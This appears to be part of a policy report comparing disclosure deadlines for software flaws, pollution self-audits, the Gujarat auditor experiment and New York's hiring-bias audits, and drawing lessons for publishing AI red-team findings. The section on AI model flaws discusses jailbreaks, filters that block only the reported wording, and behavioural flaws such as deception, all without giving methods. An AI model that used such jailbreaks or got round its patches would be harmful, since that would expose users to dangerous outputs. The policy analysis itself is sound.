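### How coordinated disclosure works

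In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw privately reports it to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The report explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real, and writes and releases a fix, called a patch. The finder, the vendor or both then publish a description of the flaw. If the publication deadline passes without a patch, the finder publishes anyway.

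When a vendor doesn't respond to a report of a flaw, the finder can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the center analyses the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the vendor. Since October 2000, CERT/CC has generally published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is available.

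CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows publication before its 45-day deadline if attackers are already using a flaw, and after it if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days demanding for a large organization and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also publishes vendors' statements when they disagree with its assessment. An AI rule could require publication of developers' statements in the same way, so that they could answer a finding without editing it.

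### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has since its early years given vendors 90 days before it publishes a flaw. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish for more than a decade before that. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had released a patch much earlier. It hoped that vendors would patch sooner to give users more time to install the update. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors developed patches, and vendors still worried that details were coming out before most users had updated.

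From 2021, if a vendor patched a flaw within the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. If the vendor fixed a flaw on day 40, the details came out on day 70. If it missed the deadline, they came out on day 90, unless it had arranged a 14-day extension for a patch that was nearly ready. Fixing a flaw changed only the publication date, whereas the PCAOB's rule lets accounting firms keep a criticism secret by fixing it.

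The 2025 change dealt with a different delay, between a supplier fixing a flaw and users getting the fix. Phone makers, for example, may take months to pass a chip maker's software fix on to their customers. Project Zero began announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting each flaw. Willis (2025) hoped that phone makers and others would then know to ask for the fix. The announcements contain no technical details, and Willis argued that attackers gain little from learning that a complex product has a flaw.

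### Whether publication speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compares how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day before publication would have about a 2.5 percent chance afterwards, and the typical wait would fall from about 69 days to about 27.

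Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw. A finding about an AI system might similarly have more effect if published by an established public body than on a researcher's blog.

The study is observational, so some of the difference may have other causes. A flaw that becomes public early may be easy to find or already under attack, and the vendor might have hurried to fix it anyway. The estimate is also for the effect of publication itself, whereas with a deadline, the threat of publication is meant to make vendors act beforehand.

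Project Zero's records are more informative about the threat of publication. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The other 60 became public without a patch. Some early figures exaggerate the success. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the deadline for 95 percent of the 73 flaws filed and fixed since the previous October. That count excluded flaws still unfixed in February, so a flaw reported in December counted only if its vendor fixed it quickly.

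None of these figures includes a comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. The contrast with the earlier fixes that took over six months suggests that deadlines helped, but software companies also got better at releasing updates over the same years. Deadlines also don't always get flaws fixed on time, even at the company that imposes them. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six unfixed flaws past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

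Deadlines can also change which flaws get fixed first. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have fixed the flaws it reported before others that had no deadline. An AI developer might similarly neglect a worse flaw found by its own staff to fix one that an auditor is about to publish.

Vendors may also release a weak patch just to meet the deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, normally allowed 120 days. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that the initiative responded to a growing number of ineffective patches by shortening the deadline when an earlier patch had failed, to 30 days for the most dangerous flaws and up to 90 for the least dangerous.

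### How long the private period should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long a flaw stays private and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. Without outside pressure, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society. The public body should therefore shorten the private period to speed up the vendor, even though publishing a flaw before it is patched exposes users to attackers who read the notice.

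The best deadline depends on what attackers already know, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of flaws take at least 30 days to fix and the other half at least 90, and that vendors use all the time they are allowed. Without a deadline, they take 180 days. Once an unfixed flaw is public, attackers do 10 units of damage a day. While it is private, they do less damage because fewer of them know about it.

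| Deadline | Average damage if attackers do 1 a day in the private period | If they do 6 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 1,080 |
| 90 days | 90 | 540 |
| 60 days | 210 | 510 |
| 30 days | 330 | 480 |

In this example, a 90-day deadline is best when secrecy protects users well. A 30-day deadline is then worse than no deadline, because it leaves half the flaws public and unfixed for 60 days. When many attackers find the flaws on their own, secrecy protects users less, and 30 days becomes best once the damage in the private period exceeds half the damage after publication.

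Arora, Telang and Xu also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off a feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline. But this can increase total harm, because users who can't protect themselves may suffer more.

### How AI changed the deadlines in 2026

In November 2026 Project Zero abandoned its 2021 policy and began publishing details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. It will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives three reasons, all related to language models. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw before Project Zero publishes it. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting another 30 days protects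 few users. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate over each one.

Anthropic, an AI developer that uses its models to find flaws in other organizations' software, is also cutting its 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from January 2027, vendors will get 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero rejects basing deadlines on severity because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

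GNOME, a volunteer project that makes desktop software for Linux, shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 in August. Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) reports that its maintainers tended either to fix a flaw within a few weeks or to leave it until the deadline, so the longer period achieved little. The Linux kernel project adopted immediate disclosure for reports that appear to be AI-generated, because it assumes attackers probably already know about those flaws.

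OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable for publishing flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, though it may publish without it if the vendor doesn't act or attackers are using the flaw.

The case for shorter deadlines depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as researchers, which is hard to measure. Researchers do sometimes find the same flaws as each other. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. This is only one case, but attackers can use similar tools.

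Vendors may not be able to keep up with shorter deadlines. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent. Some of those reports were recent and others may have been mistaken, so the share of real flaws that eventually get a patch will be higher. The volume of reports is also a problem. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

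Project Zero's own list suggests that a 30-day deadline would be a big change. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved by early November, only 19 took 30 days or less, and 21 took more than 60. Vendors might have worked faster under a shorter deadline, but these figures also leave out flaws that were still open.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors told Project Zero an immediate cut to the disclosure deadline could expose unfixed flaws and lead some vendors to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". These are forecasts, since neither Project Zero's 30-day deadline nor Anthropic's has taken effect.

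A finder can also relax its own deadline. VulnCheck, a security company, noted that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published. In November Anthropic said it was giving maintainers another 30 days on overdue serious flaws. Project Zero has been stricter, extending its deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases. A legal deadline would not depend on the finder's willingness to enforce it, but it would still need exceptions. Project Zero extended one deadline to give vendors 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

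### Flaws in AI models

Many flaws in AI models, like Spectre and Meltdown, are harder to fix than an ordinary error that a programmer can correct in a few lines. Behavioural flaws such as deception may have no known fix, and a filter against a jailbreak may stop the reported wording but miss a slightly different one. A fixed deadline could encourage developers to settle for such a filter. A publication rule could guard against this, as the Zero Day Initiative did, by having the tester retest the fix and giving the developer a shorter deadline if it fails.

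AI developers can deploy repairs faster than software vendors when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because a repair reaches every user at once without their having to install it. The developer can also restrict a risky feature within hours while it works on a full repair. This supports a short deadline for temporary protection and a longer one for the repair itself. Neither advantage applies to a model that users have downloaded and run themselves.

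The same jailbreak may also work on several developers' models. If the finder tells only one developer and then publishes, the others' users are exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues (2025), calls for a system that passes reports to everyone a flaw may affect. It also proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports, which would help developers reproduce a flaw and judge its importance. Software has coordinators such as CERT/CC and shared lists of flaws, but the AI equivalents are much less developed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, treats as an open question what the deadline should be when a jailbreak affects every business using a model.

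Telling more companies also makes leaks more likely. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing cause leaks and delay patches. In 2026 a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw private for five days, but others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. A coordinator for AI would therefore need a plan for publishing early if a finding leaked, including what each developer would switch off first.

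The greatest difference between jailbreaks and software flaws is that a published jailbreak may work for anyone who copies it. Attackers usually need several software flaws and considerable skill to build a working attack, which is partly why Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm in the short term. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the answer may also be dangerous even after the developer has fixed the model.

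For such findings, a rule could require publication of the model's name, the type of harm, the dates and the result of any retest, but never the method. Project Zero's early announcements show that a finder can reveal that a flaw exists without explaining it. Readers would then have to trust the tester about the method. Anthropic's public list of findings offers a partial solution by including a hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. If Anthropic later releases the details, or shows them privately to a regulator, anyone who has them can check that they match the hash. A match proves that nobody changed the details after the hash was published, but not that the finding was correct.

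### Legal protection for outside testers

Coordinated disclosure depends on people being free to look for flaws without the vendor's permission. Testers of AI models often have less of that freedom. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service developers use to prevent misuse also deter good-faith research. A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a model may look just like someone who wants to use them, and may lose their account or face legal action.

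Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for their research. Some developers already give selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because the developer decides who takes part. Their 2025 paper combines legal protection with rules for researchers' conduct, so that a developer can tell research from abuse.

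A developer that promises not to sue researchers may still control publication. In one version of its terms for outside researchers, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has given written confirmation. By contrast, Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in other organizations' software sets a default publication date. A law protecting AI testers could require developers to accept a similar date for flaws in their own models.

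Governments protect software researchers only partly. US copyright law restricts bypassing digital locks, and its exemption for security research needs regular renewal. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that renewals were under way and that a clause to reform the UK's Computer Misuse Act was still under consideration. Such changes would not necessarily stop an AI developer from closing a researcher's account.

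Protecting outside testers could make a publication rule harder to evade. In the worked model, a developer that must publish a bad result before repairing the flaw has less reason to commission a test. If outsiders can test the same AI model and publish after a deadline, refusing a test no longer keeps the flaw secret, so the developer may prefer to find it first. This works only for what outsiders can reach, such as a product on sale. They can't examine an unreleased model, the training data or the managers' decisions without the developer's cooperation or a law that requires access.

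## Pollution audits: legal protection for findings and who pays the auditor

Outsiders usually can't inspect a factory the way they can test software that is on sale, so environmental regulators need companies to look for their own violations. But companies may have reason not to look. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state, which would never have known about the violations if Coors hadn't disclosed them, then used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

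### Why a company may prefer not to know

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) explain in *Environmental Self-Auditing* why the threat of fines can lead companies to audit themselves too little. An audit creates documents that a regulator may find and informs employees who may report the problem. Suppose a leak does $100 of harm, and the regulator has a 30 percent chance of discovering it if the company has audited itself and a 15 percent chance if it hasn't. If the company knows about the leak, a fine of $333 gives it the right incentive to fix it, because the expected fine, 0.3 × $333, roughly equals the harm.

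A company that hasn't audited itself faces an expected fine of only 0.15 × 333, or 50. If the repair costs 60, society gains 40 from finding and fixing the leak, but the company loses 10 even if the audit is free. If the repair costs 120, it isn't worth making, yet an audit would raise the company's expected fine from 50 to 100.

Doubling the fine for everyone doesn't solve the problem. A company that hadn't audited itself would then expect to pay 100, but one that had would expect to pay 200 and might spend 150 to prevent 100 of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging a company 333 if it has audited itself and 667 if it hasn't, so that it expects to pay 100 either way.

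The regulator often can't tell whether a company has audited itself, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three other ways to set fines. The first is to base the fine on how the regulator discovered the violation. If an incriminating internal document led to the discovery, the company has probably audited itself and should pay less. The second is to reduce the fine when a company reports its own violation, although it might then report minor violations to distract attention from serious ones. The third is to add a penalty for harm that the company would have fixed if it had looked. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes a company more severely if it knew about the harm.

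A publication rule makes the problem worse by widening the gap between the two chances of discovery. If developers must publish audit findings, outsiders are almost certain to learn of a flaw found in an audit, but no more likely than before to learn of one in an unaudited system. In the example, the right fine for a flaw found in an audit falls to 100, while the right fine for one discovered in an unaudited system is still 667. However, a publication rule can also show the regulator which developers have commissioned audits, which makes it easier to charge different fines.

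### Secrecy or lower fines

Many US states responded by protecting audit findings. Under an audit privilege, opponents can't obtain a company's confidential audit documents for a lawsuit or use them as evidence, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). Immunity laws protect companies from penalties for violations that they find and report themselves. Oregon passed a privilege law in November 1993, and Pfaff and Sanchirico counted 21 states with privilege laws by 2000. Illinois, which will require AI developers to publish audit reports, passed an environmental audit privilege in January 1995 and repealed it in August 2005, according to *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*.

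These laws can include exceptions. The *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill for state legislators drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), withdraws the privilege from companies that wilfully disregard environmental laws or repeatedly violate them. It also lets the state ask a judge to decide in a closed hearing whether it may see a report.

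The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposes both privilege and immunity. Its *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) argues that a privilege can hide the cause and extent of a violation from the people it harmed. The agency's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, reduces penalties without making the findings secret. The EPA divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the law and a punitive part for the seriousness of the violation. It waives the whole punitive part if the company meets nine conditions, and 75 percent of it if the only condition the company misses is finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme. It can still collect the money the company saved.

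The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and, in most cases, correct it within 60. EPA excludes repeat violations, violations that cause serious harm, and violations found through testing that the law already requires. A similar policy for AI would therefore reward a developer for reporting findings from a voluntary red-team test, but not from a compulsory audit.

The EPA publishes the settlements it reaches under the policy but doesn't routinely ask for the audit reports behind them. The public can therefore learn about a violation without seeing the full audit report. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to publish a flaw but reduce the penalty if the developer found and fixed it. Legislators can decide separately whether the public sees a finding and how far a regulator may use it to punish the developer.

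### Whether legal protection leads to more audits and less pollution

In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey cited by the EPA, more than 90 percent of companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. The threat of inspection thus appears to encourage audits, even if the risk of self-incrimination discourages them. More than half said they would audit more in return for lower penalties, but companies had an obvious interest in saying so.

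By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the Audit Policy to report actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. We can't tell from these figures how many of them would have audited themselves anyway. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in 2004 that the policy encouraged companies to find and report violations, but that these were minor compared with the ones the EPA found itself. Companies may have chosen not to report their worst violations, a risk raised in the 2000 article, or may have assumed that the worst ones wouldn't qualify.

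Studies of compliance and pollution have mixed results. Stafford (2005) found evidence that the federal policy and similar state policies had improved compliance at hazardous-waste facilities. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution. They attribute the reduction to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it.

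In *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found no significant long-run effect of self-audits at Michigan manufacturing plants on compliance or on the chance of a government inspection. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to audit themselves, perhaps because their managers feared what they would find or because the plants were badly managed. If voluntary audits do little to improve compliance, a rule that discourages them does little harm.

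That conclusion would be too strong. Khanna and Widyawati (2011) found better compliance with air-pollution law at facilities whose parent companies had audit programmes, though they looked at compliance in the same period rather than years later. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2015), in *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation*, found that the estimated effect of audits depended on whether the analysis accounted for companies' incentives to run all their facilities the same way. Hester (2022) notes that there are still no comprehensive data on whether audit privileges help or hinder.

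The evidence from Guerrero and Innes gives some support to the worry that exposing AI findings would reduce voluntary testing. But audit privilege mainly limits how opponents can use a document in court, so repealing it might not have the same effect as publishing a report. Polluters also fear audit findings because the findings are evidence of a violation, whereas a dangerous flaw in an AI model may not break any law.

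### The experiment in Gujarat

A company can also avoid bad findings by paying an auditor who won't report them. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors were supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, although the court set safeguards, including a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant and loss of certification for false reports.

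Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees to carry out.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement in the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

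At plants under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they found. Teams from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

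Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements | 39% | 14% |

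Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of particle readings were over the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent were. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random. The improvement therefore didn't come only from hiring more honest people. This suggests that an auditor's reputation or training doesn't guarantee an honest report if the auditor has a financial reason to please the client.

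Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the new system as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply at the new-system plants when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. But the researchers didn't randomize the bonuses separately, so something else could have caused the rise. They argue that the parts of the package reinforce one another. With fixed pay alone, for example, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor or offer a bribe.

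### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mostly because they released less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

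The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The improvement from more honest audits was concentrated at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

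None of this required publication. The auditors reported to the plants and the regulator, which had the power to act on what it read.

### What publication would have added

Publishing the old reports would have misled readers, because auditors passed many readings that were over the legal limits. Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that about 56 percent of readings were within the limits, but auditors reported about 85 percent. Even if auditors never wrongly failed a reading, only about two in three of their passes were correct. Under the new system, by a similar calculation, up to nine in ten passes would have been correct.

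Publication could still have made outsiders suspicious, because anyone who collected the old reports would have seen how many particle readings fell just under the limit. But plants that cut pollution only as far as the law required might have produced the same pattern. The repeat measurements ruled out that explanation, which readers could have done only by taking measurements of their own.

A law that lets AI developers choose and pay their own verification organizations would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, even if it required every report to be published. Lennox and Pittman found that accounting firms with bad peer reviews often switched reviewers even though the verdicts were public. Publication might discourage an AI auditor from lying if another tester had enough access to check the work and expose the lie.

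### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pollution is much easier to check than the safety of an AI model. Gujarat limits airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and its auditors and the engineering colleges measured them with the same equipment and methods. AI has no agreed unit of danger and often no legal limit. Two honest red teams may get different results when they test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, because they may differ in skill, time or access, or in what they consider meaningful help.

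Paying AI auditors for accuracy is risky. In Gujarat, a second measurement was a reasonable standard of truth. An AI auditor whose pay depended on agreeing with a second team might leave out an unusual but important finding because the other team would probably miss it. A regulator could still ask the second team to rerun the first team's prompts on the same version of the model. That would show whether the reported results were real, but not whether the first team had chosen good prompts or failed to try obvious attacks. A compliance audit would be easier to check, because a second auditor could look at the same records and see whether a required test had taken place.

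Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to do similar work, and an audit took about three days of visits a year. Few organizations can examine a frontier model, and their expertise varies. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems. A regulator might assign an AI auditor for several years and pay it from a levy on developers, so that a developer couldn't dismiss it after a bad report.

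## Bias audits of face recognition and hiring software

Researchers don't need a company's cooperation to test software it sells to the public, and they can publish findings that name the company. They did this with face-analysis software in 2018. In 2023 New York City tried to get similar information about hiring software through a law that made employers responsible for commissioning and publishing the audits.

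### The face-analysis audits of 2018

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female, a simpler task than identifying the person. Standard photograph collections were the usual test of accuracy, but lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one widely used collection and 86.2 percent of another. Software can fail badly on a small group and still score well on such a test. If darker-skinned women appear in 5 percent of the photographs and the software gets a third of them wrong, those mistakes add less than 2 percentage points to its overall error rate.

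Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers judged sex from names, titles and appearance. They calculated error rates separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. No product misclassified the sex of more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but the worst error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 percent.

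The researchers made the results known through what Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, call a structured disclosure procedure. Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by between 5.7 and 8.3 points overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software got 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women wrong, and that of a smaller company, Kairos, got 22.5 percent wrong. (The paper's abstract gives the reductions simply as percentages. If they were proportional, the worst of the three original products would still have been less accurate for darker-skinned women than Kairos's, which would hardly fit the paper's conclusion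 that Amazon and Kairos lagged well behind.)

These results are old and don't measure the accuracy of current products. They remain some of the best evidence that companies repair AI systems after outsiders publish bad results, but they don't prove that naming the companies caused the repairs. The first audit didn't test Amazon's or Kairos's software, which may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The companies also differed in other ways, and any of them might have released a better version that year anyway.

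The companies learned of the flaw from the first audit and came under public pressure at the same time, much as PCAOB inspections combine criticism with publicity. A private letter with the same figures might have been enough. To separate the two effects, a researcher could send ten companies their results privately, publish the results of five chosen at random, and later retest all ten.

The second test should also use new photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru offered their collection for download, so a company could have adjusted its software to do well on those faces. Raji and Buolamwini used the same collection, so their results can't show how much of the improvement carried over to other people.

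Even so, none of the companies could avoid the audit by refusing to commission it or by leaving darker-skinned women out of its scope, whereas New York City's law gave employers both options.

### What New York City requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and after two postponements the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. It may keep using the tool whatever the audit finds. The law's supporters hoped that publication would let applicants avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

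The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The summary must give ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

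Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, but a published ratio of 0.7 could attract federal investigators or help a rejected applicant sue.

The ratio depends on whose applications the auditor counts, so an employer can report a reassuring one without being dishonest. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 42 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.70. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the published audits and found that many tools could have breached the four-fifths rule when such missing data were taken into account.

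The city also lets employers that use the same software pool their data. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 50 of 100 of each at another, the first company's ratio is 0.6. The pooled ratio is 0.8, and the first company may publish that figure as long as its own data are in the pool.

The rules also let employers exclude data from some past periods if they disclose the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, since ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In an early set of reports, this exception removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

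### How employers can avoid the duty

Employers can avoid a bad ratio even more simply by deciding that the law doesn't cover their tool. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers.

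This definition depends on how an employer uses a tool, not on what the tool does. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first weights its score at 40 percent and interviews and experience at 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so it doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

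The definition was disputed from the start. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the city's final draft of the rules and interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, mostly as auditors. Civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because it would let employers exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

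### How many employers published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as job applicants might, for up to half an hour per employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
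| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or restaurants. The students could also have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Later searches found more audits, but still few. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of these companies used software to manage job applications. Much of that software may not count as an automated decision tool under the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

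Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have chosen to hide a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they don't know how many are required to.

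When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 completed a survey, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Dropping the tools removes any bias they introduced, but applicants are better off only if the human reviewers who replace the tools are less biased, and the law doesn't require employers to publish selection rates for those reviewers.

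### Whether employers hid bad results

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But according to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

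One employer had taken down its audit before the students began searching. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, in which case it no longer needed to post an audit. It didn't reply when the researchers asked.

This evidence suggests that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, but it isn't conclusive. The auditors described their own clients from memory, and employers with fairer tools may be more willing to commission an audit. The 386 ratios also came from only 13 distinct reports, so a few unusually good tools could have strongly affected the total.

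Employers with bad results have a financial reason to break the law by withholding their audits. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If, hypothetically, publishing a ratio of 0.7 created a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million, the expected cost would be $200,000. Withholding the audit would then be cheaper unless the employer had at least a 37 percent chance of receiving the maximum fine. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from a lawsuit, so it has little reason to withhold its audit.

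The EPA dealt with a similar problem in pollution by reducing penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body offers employers a comparable safe harbour for publishing a bias audit.

### Why silence costs employers so little

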